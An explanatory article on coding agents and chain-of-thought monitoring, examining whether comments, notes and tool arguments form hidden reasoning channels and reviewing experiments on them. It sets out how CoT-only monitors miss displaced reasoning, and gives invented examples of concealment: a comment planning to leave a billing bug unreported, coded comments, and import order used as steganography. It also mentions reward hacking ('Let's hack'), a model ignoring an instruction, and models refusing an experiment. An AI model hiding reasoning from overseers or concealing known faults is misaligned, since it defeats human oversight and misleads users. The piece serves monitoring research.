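# Code as a hidden reasoning channel for coding agents

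## Coding agents, their chain of thought and the monitors that read it

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It writes text, calls tools such as a command line or a file editor, reads the results, and repeats this until it has something to report. Most current agents also write a chain of thought (CoT), which is text in a designated reasoning channel, before they act or answer. Developers use this text for oversight. A monitor, usually a second language model, reads the agent's record and flags misbehaviour. The chain of thought is often the most informative part of that record because the agent may state its intentions there.

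However, a coding agent also writes a lot outside its chain of thought. It names variables, comments on its code, keeps notes in files and describes its changes for colleagues. If some of its reasoning went into those places, a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss it. If that reasoning also took a form that no outside reader could understand, even a monitor that reads everything might miss it. Either route is a hidden reasoning channel.

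### One session, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message to the user or with a tool call, a structured request to run a command, edit a file or use a service. For a tool call, the harness carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model replies with a message, which ends the turn.

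Take an invented case. A company's billing program charges customers for 31 days in every month, a test for February fails, and a user asks the agent to fix it. The agent begins in its chain of thought: the test expects 28 days and gets 31, so the number is probably a constant somewhere, and the billing file is the place to look. It makes a tool call to print that file. The harness appends the contents, among them a line that multiplies the daily rate by 31. The agent then creates a scratch file, `notes.md`, with two lines for its own use, one giving the cause and one a reminder that the refund code may contain the same mistake. Its next tool call replaces the faulty function with this one:

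```python
def monthly_charge(rate, year, month):
    # monthrange knows about leap years, so February needs no special case
    days_in_month = calendar.monthrange(year, month)[1]
    return rate * days_in_month
```

The edit contains two more pieces of free text, the comment after the hash sign and the identifier `days_in_month`. The comment has no effect on what the program does, and the agent could have called the identifier `x` or `fish` with the same result. The agent runs the tests, they pass, and it commits the change with the message "Charge for actual days in month; refunds not yet checked". It then tells the user what it changed in a final report.

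All of this text goes into the context window, the span of text that a model can take in at one time. In Codex, as Bolin points out, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the agent can still read its first thoughts, its notes and its comment when it writes its commit message. The reasoning is also sent back, as an encrypted item that OpenAI's server can decrypt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar arrangement in its documentation. Thinking is generated content like the text that follows it, but it is separate from the official response, and the user's software passes an encrypted copy back on later turns. Mechanically, then, a comment and a thought are the same sort of thing to the model, since both are tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that it produced earlier and can read again. It can use either as working memory, to store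 intermediate results for later use.

Comments and notes can outlast an agent's thoughts. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's newer models keep the thinking from earlier turns by default, while the interface removes it for many older ones. The file `notes.md` stays on the disk in all these cases, and an agent can open it again a week later.

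A model that can read a piece of text may still make poor use of it. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, compute MD5, a standard function that turns a message into a short digest. The model had to make 196 dependent tool calls and carry four numbers exactly from each call to the next. At one provider, it got the digest right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one, while another 71 runs produced none. Success depended on feeding the model's reasoning back to it at every turn. When Pai and Xian put the same text in the visible message instead of the reasoning channel, the model still failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls.

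Pai and Xian conclude that working memory is specific to the reasoning channel. That seems right for one fairly small model on one task, in the format its developer trained it to use. But it looks more like a habit from training than a limit on what models can do. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) reports the opposite habit in a model trained to write a short plan in its thinking channel and then do every later step in program code, with ordinary language only in inline comments. Its final answer came from the code in 99.2% of cases. So a model can reason in code, at least if it has learned to.

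### What each monitor sees

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, notes that language models now commonly review an agent's actions (its tool calls and outputs), its chain of thought (CoT), or both. The three kinds of monitor are therefore CoT-only, action-only and full-transcript. On the billing session, they would see the following.

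| Text in the session | CoT-only | Action-only | Full-transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thoughts about the failing test | yes | no | yes |
| Tool call to print the billing file | no | yes | yes |
| Scratch file `notes.md` | no | yes, in the call that writes it | yes |
| Comment about leap years | no | yes, in the edit | yes |
| Identifier `days_in_month` | no | yes, in the edit | yes |
| Commit message | no | yes | yes |
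| Final report | no | yes | yes |

The "yes" entries assume a monitor that receives whole tool calls. A monitor that receives only the names of commands and files could detect that the agent wrote `notes.md`, but not what the file contained. A colleague reviewing the finished change can read the comment and the identifier, but can't read the scratch file if the agent deleted it before committing. What counts as an "action" also varies. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares the same three kinds of monitor, but its action-only monitor for a question-answering task receives the agent's proposed solution, including any reasoning the agent wrote into it.

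Large developers have the resources to read everything. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (October 2026) describes an OpenAI system that includes a model that examines an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For internal Codex traffic, it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Customers who want to run their own monitor have less to read. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI vendors let outsiders inspect, reports that OpenAI returns summaries of the reasoning but not the raw text, and that several of Anthropic's models leave the thinking out of the response by default. The agent's artefacts, meaning the code, files and messages it leaves behind, may be the only full text these customers can read.

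### Why the chain of thought gets the attention

An action-only monitor can see six of the seven rows in that table, but OpenAI found in earlier tests, reported in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, that monitoring actions and outputs alone did far worse than reading the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, gives two reasons to expect this, which it calls the necessity and the propensity to think out loud.

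The necessity argument rests on how a Transformer works, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer computes each token in a fixed number of layers, and information inside it moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If early layers need a result from a late layer, the model can pass it back only by writing it down as a token and reading that token on the next pass. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore go through written text. Korbak and colleagues add that models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and in practice tend to use their chain of thought much as people use words. They call the combination the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. If the gravest harms, such as a model secretly copying itself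 out of its developer's computers, take planning with that many steps, the plan has to appear somewhere a monitor can find it.

Propensity covers tasks that a model could do without writing out its reasoning. Models often state their intentions anyway, and Korbak and colleagues cite cases where a model about to exploit a flaw in its task wrote "Let's hack". They say this text might be more candid than the final answer because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, typically scores only the answer. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that training would punish in the answer.

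They recommended chain-of-thought monitoring as one layer among several, left open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and warned that a chain of thought might include only the harmless part of a model's reasoning.

The necessity argument has a further gap for coding agents. The architecture requires intermediate results to pass through tokens the model has written, but those tokens need not be in the reasoning channel. A comment in a file that the agent is editing goes out through the last layer and comes back in through the first, just as a thought does. So the argument, if it is sound, shows that the reasoning behind a hard task must appear somewhere in the full transcript. It appears in the chain of thought because of how developers train and prompt their models, which can change from one model to the next.

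Both halves of the 2025 case already look weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two quantities that match them fairly well. No-CoT capability is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning, and as it rises, fewer tasks require thinking out loud. CoT controllability is how often a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains or leaves out, and as it rises, a model could override its propensity to think out loud. The researchers call both imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more capable. One released model fits this forecast. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's September 2026 description of GPT-6 Astra as showing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought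 monitorability compared to previous models". Taylor and colleagues, who test models before their release, also report that many of the properties on which monitoring depends are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Displaced, encoded and concealed reasoning

Writing on this subject often runs together things that call for different remedies. Suppose that the billing agent has noticed the mistake in the refund code and means to leave it there without telling anyone. It could put that plan into a comment in plain English:

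```python
# Tests only cover February. Leave refunds wrong and don't mention it.
```

This is displaced reasoning: readable reasoning that the model writes outside the chain of thought. Anybody who opens the file will understand it, and it escapes a CoT-only monitor simply because that monitor never opens the file. Or the agent could write this:

```python
# t2 grey, rf grey, hold
```

If "grey" has come to mean "no test covers this" for the model, and "hold" means "say nothing", the line is encoded reasoning, whose written form means something to the model that a reader would not recover from it. A monitor with the whole transcript sees that something odd is there and cannot tell what. Now take two lines that nobody would look at twice:

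```python
import calendar
import decimal
```

These lines load two standard libraries, and the program runs the same whichever comes first. If the agent used their order to remind itself whether it has dealt with the refunds, that would be steganography, which means hiding a message in ordinary-looking content so that nobody notices it. The hidden message (here a single yes or no) is called the payload, and the import lines are the cover.

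Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, distinguish two forms of steganography. In the weaker form, steganographic messaging, a model hides something it already knows. In the stronger form, steganographic reasoning, it computes in the hidden text, writing each intermediate result into the cover and reading it back to work out the next. Other papers use these terms differently. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) uses "steganographic reasoning" for any case where a model passes information to its future self in encoded form. Schulz and colleagues class that paper's experimental setting as encoded reasoning, because the text was not disguised as innocent text.

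People have found displaced reasoning in the ordinary work of coding agents, but what is known about the encoded forms comes from experiments designed to produce them. Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning, one of the encoded forms, in a production model.

### Four conditions for a hidden channel

Odd text in a program is not yet a reasoning channel. For code to work as one, and for the channel to be hidden, four things have to hold together, and the sections that follow are built around them:

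1. The model writes reasoning there.
2. It later reads what it wrote.
3. The text helps it.
4. The monitor does not read the text, or reads it without understanding.

The billing session shows how easily one of them can fail. Its commit message mentions the refunds, but if no agent looks at the project's history again, the message carries no information from one reasoning step to another. The comment about leap years stays in the context window, where the model can read it, but the agent may have made its decision before writing the comment, in which case the comment explains the decision without having contributed to it.

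An experimenter can check whether text is load-bearing, meaning that the model does worse without it. Schulz and colleagues compare a model's score with its score when it writes no reasoning, and they also corrupt one value in the written trace to see whether the error carries through to the answer. The second check is more direct, since a model that already had the answer should still give it after the trace is corrupted.

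Whether the condition about the monitor holds depends as much on the overseer as on the model. Displaced reasoning meets it only while nobody reads the code, so a developer who switches from a CoT-only monitor to a full-transcript one has largely dealt with the problem, provided that the monitor checks comments and scratch files. Encoded reasoning can meet the condition even when the monitor reads every line. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) counts illegible or encoded reasoning as a primary way for monitoring to fail, along with reasoning that the model never writes down. To deal with encoded reasoning, the overseer has to decode the text, rewrite it so that arbitrary choices carry no information, or test whether the model needed it.

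## Reasoning that models write in comments and tool calls

Coding agents write reasoning in comments and tool calls, sometimes a great deal of it. The model generates both thoughts and comments as tokens. Some of those tokens become a chain of thought because markers set them apart, a program sorts the text by those markers, and training teaches the model which kind of text goes where.

### The reasoning channel as a convention

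OpenAI has published the format used by its downloadable GPT-OSS models, such as gpt-oss-120b, so the arrangement is easy to see. *What Is Reasoning*, by the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026), explains the format. To reason, the model writes a special token, which has a reserved meaning for the surrounding software, followed by the channel name "analysis". It then writes ordinary text and a marker that ends the message. To answer, it does the same with the channel name "final". A parser uses the markers to route the analysis text into a separate stream. OpenAI supplies such a parser with its guide to the format, including a version that sorts the text while the model is still writing. Between the markers, the reasoning and the answer are the same kind of text.

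Ronacher therefore describes where a model writes its reasoning as a "learned convention". Training also determines how much the model reasons. Many services let users choose a level of "reasoning effort". In GPT-OSS, this level is a line of text in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), and the model has learned to think more or less depending on that line. Similarly, Anthropic reported in its system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reinforcement learning taught the model to think at length and that a particular system prompt turned this behaviour on.

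Developers draw this boundary in different places. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains that GPT-OSS models can make tool calls in the middle of their chain of thought, so the harness has to return the unfinished reasoning with every tool result until the model gives its final answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says developers should drop the analysis messages after that. Newer Claude models can write a short progress update before a tool call. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes this update as a note for the person watching rather than as reasoning, but it arrives in a thinking block. A monitor that reads only the CoT may therefore receive some text that isn't reasoning and miss reasoning that appears elsewhere.

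Some developers put reasoning into tool calls on purpose. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reproduces a training prompt that gives the model a Python tool for internal reasoning, whose code the user will not see. Another prompt tells the model to prefer running code to reasoning in words wherever possible. The model in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* was also meant to reason in code. On a competition problem, its thinking only rearranged an equation. It did the calculation in a series of code blocks, checking and refining its loops in the next block.

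### When the channel is switched off

Many models let users turn reasoning off to save time and money. The software usually does this by starting the reply with text that marks the thinking as finished, which leaves the model's ability to reason intact. For Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, it inserts an empty thinking block, as *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes. DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek's models, starts the reply with the marker that closes a thinking block.

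Hybrid models, which have a thinking mode that can be turned on or off, often still reason in their answers when it is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) used a second model to classify Qwen3's replies by whether and where they contained reasoning, and concluded that hybrid models suppress it only partly. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) compared a hybrid model with one that has no thinking mode. With thinking off, the hybrid still gave longer answers, which contained words typical of a model reconsidering its work. Further training can increase this reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with thinking off raised the number of such words in one Qwen3 model from 1.3 to 13 per reply. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) attribute 42% to 79% of the accuracy gained in such training to the return of thinking.

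A coding agent can also reason in its tool calls. Ronacher reports that older models with thinking disabled reasoned in the bash tool, which runs shell commands, by echoing their thoughts to `/dev/null`, a Unix destination that discards whatever it receives. The command has no effect on the computer, but it stays in the conversation, where the model can read it at the next step. Ronacher mentions this in one sentence and provides no logs or model names. The report is anecdotal but believable, because Anthropic has reported a related fault in one of its own models.

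According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model can put thinking tags in its visible reply when thinking is off. It also occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, so the call never runs. System prompt instructions not to think make the tags more common. Anthropic mainly recommends leaving thinking on and lowering the effort.

Users can no longer turn thinking off on several leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject any request to do so, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting for it. Claude Haiku 5.5 still allows it at all but the highest effort levels. Reasoning that leaks into comments and tool calls because thinking is off should therefore become rarer among the strongest models, although many older and smaller models remain in use.

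### An experiment with reasoning in a tool argument

In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how well a tool call can replace a model's reasoning channel. They turned reasoning off and gave each model a dummy tool that accepts text and does nothing with it. The model had to call the tool once before it could answer, and could call it again if it chose. GPT-6 Astra always reasons to some extent, so they ran it at its lowest effort. For comparison, they also ran the models with their normal reasoning channel, and with neither the channel nor the tool. The table shows the percentage of 80 competition mathematics problems that each model solved.

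| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning channel | Tool argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.5 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 89.9 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 85.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5 | 77.5 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0 | 97.5 | 91.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not available | 97.5 | 93.8 |

Results on programming were similar. On 100 coding problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 47% without reasoning and 90% with either its normal reasoning channel or the tool. The tool helped some models less on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Claude Opus 4.8's score there rose from 24% to 27% with the tool and to 33% with its normal reasoning channel.

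Luo and colleagues also tested whether the text in the tool resembles a chain of thought, which high scores alone do not show. They compared it with the native reasoning of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, two open models whose native reasoning anyone can read. On a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, two native chains of thought by DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the same problem scored 0.613 on average, and a native chain paired with tool text scored 0.538. For GLM-5.2 the figures were 0.588 and 0.465. Part of the overlap must come from the problem itself, because any two attempts at it will share quantities and symbols. However, the tool text also contained a broadly similar mix of planning, exploring and checking, and it was about 1.4 times as long as the native reasoning. Given this resemblance, I would expect a monitor built for chains of thought to recognise most of the reasoning in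 these two models' tool text.

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy depended heavily on where it wrote its reasoning. When Luo and colleagues asked it to work step by step in its visible answer, with no tool, it solved 36.3% of the mathematics problems. It solved 81.3% with the tool and a minimal description of it, and 91.3%, the figure in the table, with a more insistent description. The visible answers were tidy worked solutions, less than half as long as the output with the tool. Sol seems to have learned to write answers for readers and to use tool arguments for rough work.

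The models wrote some of this reasoning in the tool even when native reasoning was available. On 47 hard problems at high effort, Sol used no native reasoning tokens while writing into the tool in 46 cases, and Astra used none in 38. When the final answer is also included, Sol used none in 38 cases and Astra in 18. A provider's report of zero reasoning tokens is therefore poor evidence that a model did not reason.

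The experiment's main limitation is that Luo and colleagues required the models to use the tool. The results show that a tool call can contain reasoning nearly as useful as a model's usual reasoning, but not how often an agent would use one that way unasked. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can compare the closed models' tool text with their raw reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have written this text only because they were asked to. The method also failed on Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which refused or returned errors.

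### Signed, encrypted and summarised thinking

Luo and colleagues needed a dummy tool because OpenAI and Anthropic send customers the raw chain of thought only in encrypted form. A Claude model's thinking block holds the encrypted copy in a field called a signature, although a cryptographic signature normally proves who wrote a text and leaves the text readable. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who experimented with such blocks for *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), found that they grew with the amount of thinking and that tampering with the encrypted data produced an error. He concluded that the field holds authenticated ciphertext, which conceals a text and exposes any change to it.

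The customer's software has to return this copy because, as Green explains, the server does not always keep a conversation between requests. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* warns that losing the reasoning can make answers worse and that the model may use tokens repeating earlier work. Anthropic has added further checks to its newest models. If the customer's software changes an earlier message, the thinking blocks after it fail a check, and some models' blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. Anthropic says the account check helps keep a leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside it.

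A different model writes any summary of Claude's reasoning that customers get. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports looking for the reasoning in session logs on a personal computer and finding a 600-character signature with no text. McCanna warns developers to know this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

Customers can read every code comment word for word, because the harness needs the full code to save or run it. A plan in a comment is therefore more visible to them than the same plan in the chain of thought, which would arrive as a summary or not at all. However, Anthropic's signature covers only the thinking block, so it gives no warning if a program alters a comment in transit.

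### Working in comments while thinking is on

One user noticed this difference in 2026 while building a program in which one model audits another's answers. In the program's records, the user found a thinking block in which Claude briefly stated what it meant to do. More of the reasoning was in a tool call, where the Python code began with several lines of comments. In these, Claude puzzled over the encoding of some signed data and corrected itself, starting sentences with words such as "Wait" and "Actually". The comments had no signature, and the user worried that the audit was missing some of Claude's thoughts. The user also reported that Claude had ignored an instruction to use a checking script only on short messages.

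The observation has several possible innocent explanations. Anthropic signs only thinking blocks, so an unsigned tool call is normal. Anthropic also says the visible thinking was only a summary, so the same reasoning may have appeared in the raw chain of thought, which the user could not see. Some older Claude models think between tool calls only if the developer enables an option. Without it, a model that gets a surprising result has no thinking block in which to consider it before writing the next script. The model also had a real problem to work out, because the program, as the user later discovered, had been sending badly encoded data. This is one person's observation, with no comparison runs, and it supports only the claim that self-correcting reasoning can appear in a comment. Anthropic now states that on Claude Opus 4.7 and most later models, reasoning between tool calls always appears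 in thinking blocks, but that statement does not cover what the models write in comments inside the calls.

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) provide better evidence in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*. They ran five models on 100 contest problems in four programming languages, with reasoning enabled throughout, to learn why agents use more tokens in some languages than in others. In some of the 2,000 sessions, agents solved problems in comments before writing code. Google's Gemma spent two turns deriving a solution in comments and then translated it into a working program. On another problem, Qwen wrote a 35-line Java solution with 3,439 lines of comments.

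Wu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but they labeled each stretch of work between two versions of a program. One label covers tentative work in comments, unfinished code or exploratory scripts. It applied to 6% to 10% of Gemma's stretches (depending on the language), 4% to 5% of Qwen's and at most 1% of GLM-5.2's. These figures are only a rough guide, because the label covers more than comments and an agent could plan in a comment during a stretch that received another label.

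This may also have a simple cause, the limit on reasoning tokens. Wu and colleagues set it at 6,000 for Gemma and Qwen, and a model that reaches it halfway through a problem may just continue in the next place where it can write. GLM-5.2 had a looser limit and did less tentative work, which fits this explanation, but it also needed far fewer tokens to reach a correct program. Running the same model under several limits would show whether the limit is the cause.

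### Which conditions these cases meet

In all these cases, the model writes reasoning outside its chain of thought. There is good evidence that it later reads this text in the Gemma case, where the model turned its commented derivation into code, and in the dummy tool case, where the tool's contents went back to the model before it answered. In the user's log, the comments came before the code in the same script, so Claude had them in its context while writing the rest, but this does not show that it relied on them.

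The large gains with the dummy tool are strong evidence that tool arguments meet the condition that the text helps, but this result does not necessarily extend to comments. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) tested comments by prompting models to write several kinds, including some that contained the reasoning behind the code.

The condition about the monitor holds only if the monitor reads nothing but the chain of thought (CoT). Such a monitor might have nothing to read in a session with thinking off. The reasoning in these cases is displaced, but it isn't encoded or disguised.

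None of these cases shows an intent to hide reasoning, either. Luo and colleagues required their models to use the tool, and DeepSeek trained its model to reason in one. Qwen wrote its thousands of lines of comments in its solution file. The user's log comes closer to being suspicious, because Claude had reportedly disregarded an instruction, but the comments were about a data format and contained no plan to conceal anything. Even the thoughts that older models sent to `/dev/null` remained in the command text, where anyone with access to the tool calls could read them.

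## Whether text in code helps the model reason

A model that fills its program with comments may be using them to reason, or it may only be imitating the code it learned from. The dummy tool raised scores a great deal, but the models used it for long, rough working, and most comments are shorter and tidier, so they need a separate test. Dangfeng Pan, Zhensu Sun and colleagues ran one in *Talking to Itself While Coding* (September 2026). They measured pass@1, the percentage of problems for which a model's first program passes all the tests. Most of their problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competitive programming tasks that call for a single Python file.

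### Commenting habits and scores

Pan and colleagues first measured how much 88 models comment when given no instructions about commenting. The amount was almost unrelated to success. Comments made up 71.4% of output tokens for one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a pass@1 of 81.5%, and 0.1% for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, an open model with a pass@1 of 81.0%. Most models also commented about as much on the problems they failed as on those they solved.

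The kind of comment was not much more informative. Across 13 models, those whose comments more often explained their choices, rather than describing what a line does, tended to score higher. The rank correlation was 0.61, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of correlations tested.

These comparisons can't show whether comments help a model reason, because they leave out the chain of thought. Most of the 16 models that scored at least 80% are reasoning models, which think at length before they start the program. Nemotron had probably solved the problem before it wrote any code, and some of Gemini's comments may only have repeated its earlier thinking. Testing whether a comment affects what a model does next requires changing the comment while keeping everything else the same.

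### Comments borrowed from a stronger model

Pan and colleagues used three stronger models (Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7) and four small ones with roughly four to nine billion parameters. They told each stronger model to attempt every problem and to start with 5 to 15 lines of comments explaining its approach. They then discarded the code and put the comments at the start of a small model's reply, as though the small model had written them, and the small model continued from there. The table gives the change in pass@1, in percentage points, compared with the same small model on the same problems without the borrowed comments.

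| What the small model received | Average change | Range over 12 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from a solution that passed | +17.2 | +8.3 to +25.9 |
| The same comments, lines shuffled | +11.7 | +4.7 to +19.0 |
| Comments from a solution that failed | about 0 | −5.4 to +4.3 |
| Random text of the same length | −17.9 | −29.9 to −10.2 |
| Comments for a different problem | −20.8 | −34.1 to −15.3 |

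One problem shows how a correct comment helps. The program is given a typed string and must count the strings the typist could have intended, assuming they held down a key for too long at most once. For "aabbb" the answer is 4: the string as it stands, the string with one "a" fewer, and the string with one or two fewer "b"s. On its own, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the groups of letters, which gives 6. When given the borrowed comment, which explained that the extra letters in each group have to be added up, it wrote the correct formula.

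The row for failed solutions is weaker evidence than it looks. A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, and the small models could solve hardly any of those with or without help, so their scores could not change much. Pan and colleagues dealt with this by damaging good comments. They had another model change one essential point in each correct block, such as the name of the algorithm, while keeping the block's length and confident tone. On average this altered 2.3 lines out of about 10. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of these problems alone, 70.8% with the correct comments, and 48.2% with the damaged ones. The other three models also fell back to roughly the scores they had without comments. This is the best evidence in the study that the gain comes from correct content, since the problems and the look of the comments stayed the same.

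Comments for the wrong problem did more harm than random text, which suggests that the models follow whatever the comments describe. The harm was greatest on easy problems, which a small model would often have solved without the comments.

The result for shuffled lines matters most for the question of reasoning. If each line depended on the one before it, shuffling should have removed the gain, yet the small models kept about two thirds of it. Pan and colleagues conclude that the lines work mostly as separate hints and not as a derivation. Any step-by-step reasoning had already happened in the stronger model, and the small models used its conclusions. The experiment therefore shows that a model reads comments in its own reply and acts on them, but not that it can use comments as working memory, writing down one intermediate result to reach the next.

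Competitive programming is also very different from ordinary software work. To narrow the gap, the researchers repeated the main comparison on 61 tasks in C# and 130 in Java, where a model had to write a whole class inside a real repository and pass that repository's tests. Across the four small models, correct comments gained 41 solutions in Java and lost 16, while comments for a different task gained 18 and lost 65. In C#, correct comments helped two of the models and made no difference to the other two. The effect therefore extends beyond single files, though it is less consistent in repositories. The models still wrote each class in one attempt, whereas a coding agent would run the tests and might discover that a comment had misled it.

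### What rewording does to the benefit

If a comment helped because its wording carried a private code, rewording it should remove the benefit. Pan and colleagues had a model rewrite the correct comments in four ways and gave the rewritten comments to two of the small models. The figures are changes in points relative to the original correct comments.

| Rewrite | Qwen3-8B | Seed-Coder-8B |
|---|---|---|
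| Different words, same meaning | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Tentative tone ("maybe", "I think") | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Cut to roughly half the length | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Vague, with specifics removed | −7.0 | −5.3 |

Rewording every line reduced the gain by one point, a difference that chance could easily produce. The full gain was 17.2 points for Qwen and 14.4 for Seed-Coder. Making the text vague was the only change that reliably hurt both models. The vague version was still true, but it replaced named algorithms with broad categories and exact conditions with loose phrases. The models benefited from the sort of information that a programmer reading the comment would also find useful.

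Comments can therefore help a model reason even when their meaning is in plain view. This makes oversight easier, because a monitor that understands the comments gets the same information from them as the model does. However, the experiment had little chance of finding a private code, because the stronger models wrote their comments when asked for an explanation, and the readers were different models that had no chance to learn a code from them. A model trained to write notes for its own later use is a separate case, and the same rewording test would be informative there.

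### Comments that a model writes for itself

In a real session, the agent writes its own comments. Pan and colleagues therefore used no borrowed text and gave 14 models various instructions about commenting, including one that forbade comments. The table shows eight of the models, including all those with a significant loss.

| Model | Comments by default (% of tokens) | pass@1 by default | pass@1 with comments forbidden |
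|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 58.6 | 53.7 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.5 | 72.5 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 39.4 | 59.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 36.3 | 55.9 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.7 | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.4 | 85.1 | 84.8 |

The results show a clearer pattern than the researchers describe: every heavy commenter that mostly complied with the ban on comments got worse, and none of the light commenters got significantly worse. Six of the 14 models normally spend more than a fifth of their tokens on comments, and four of those six lost between 6 and 15 points. The other two, Qwen3-235B and MiMo-V2-Flash, were the only models that largely ignored the ban. Comments still made up about a quarter of their output, compared with less than 10% for the other 12 models.

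The comment ban comes closer to showing that models reason in comments than the borrowed comments do, because it removed the models' own text. It isn't conclusive, because the instruction also forbade explanatory text in general and so may have stopped a model from working in prose around the program. It also pushed heavy commenters furthest from their usual way of writing, which could lower their scores by itself. A cleaner test would be to let the model write its comments, delete them before it starts on the code, and measure the effect on its score.

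Asking the models to write more comments helped much less than giving them borrowed ones. Of the four small models, only Qwen3-8B improved reliably, gaining 4.4 points when told to write several lines of explanation before each major block. Correct borrowed comments had raised its score by 18.1 points on average, so its own comments recovered about 24% of that gain. The other three models did not improve reliably under any of the instructions. Two further experiments tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B. One asked for a more demanding plan, and the other had the model write a plan and then gave it back to the model. Both changed the models' scores by less than two points. Gemini's own plans did not significantly help it, although its comments had helped all four small models.

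That is what one would expect if a comment transmits knowledge. A stronger model can write a comment that corrects a weaker model's mistake, such as multiplying instead of adding, but a plan the weaker model writes itself will repeat the mistake. But the finding seems to conflict with the dummy tool experiment, where GPT-5.6 Sol nearly doubled its score on coding problems by writing to itself. The most likely explanation is that Sol used the tool to try things out at length and check them, whereas a short plan at the top of a file usually describes an approach the model has already chosen. Reasoning models may also have done their exploring in the chain of thought, leaving little for the comments to add. If so, "Wait" and "Actually" comments, in which a model corrects itself, are more likely than ordinary documentation to help the model reason.

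### Comments and names already in the program

Coding agents spend much of their time reading existing code, some of which they wrote in earlier sessions. Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, studied how comments affect a model's ability to fix faulty Java methods. They trained two fairly old code models, CodeT5+ and DeepSeek-Coder, with and without comments, then tested each version both ways. Comments raised accuracy up to threefold when they were present in both training and testing. The most influential comments described how a method works.

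Fewer than a fifth of the methods in this study came with comments, and many of those comments were poor. To simulate a well-documented project, Vitale and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write new ones from the corrected version of each method. Comments written that way can give away the repair, so a threefold improvement is probably more than a developer should expect from ordinary documentation. But the setup resembles a hidden channel, where an agent that already knows the answer leaves it in a comment and later returns to a file whose code does not contain it.

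Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether comments help a model that is only reading code. *Inside Out* (Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed, 2025) reviews several of them. Liu and colleagues found that most models understood long stretches of code better after the comments were removed. Macke and Doyle found that incorrect comments made models considerably worse at writing unit tests, while missing comments had little effect. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that the small models they tested did worse with a misleading comment than with none.

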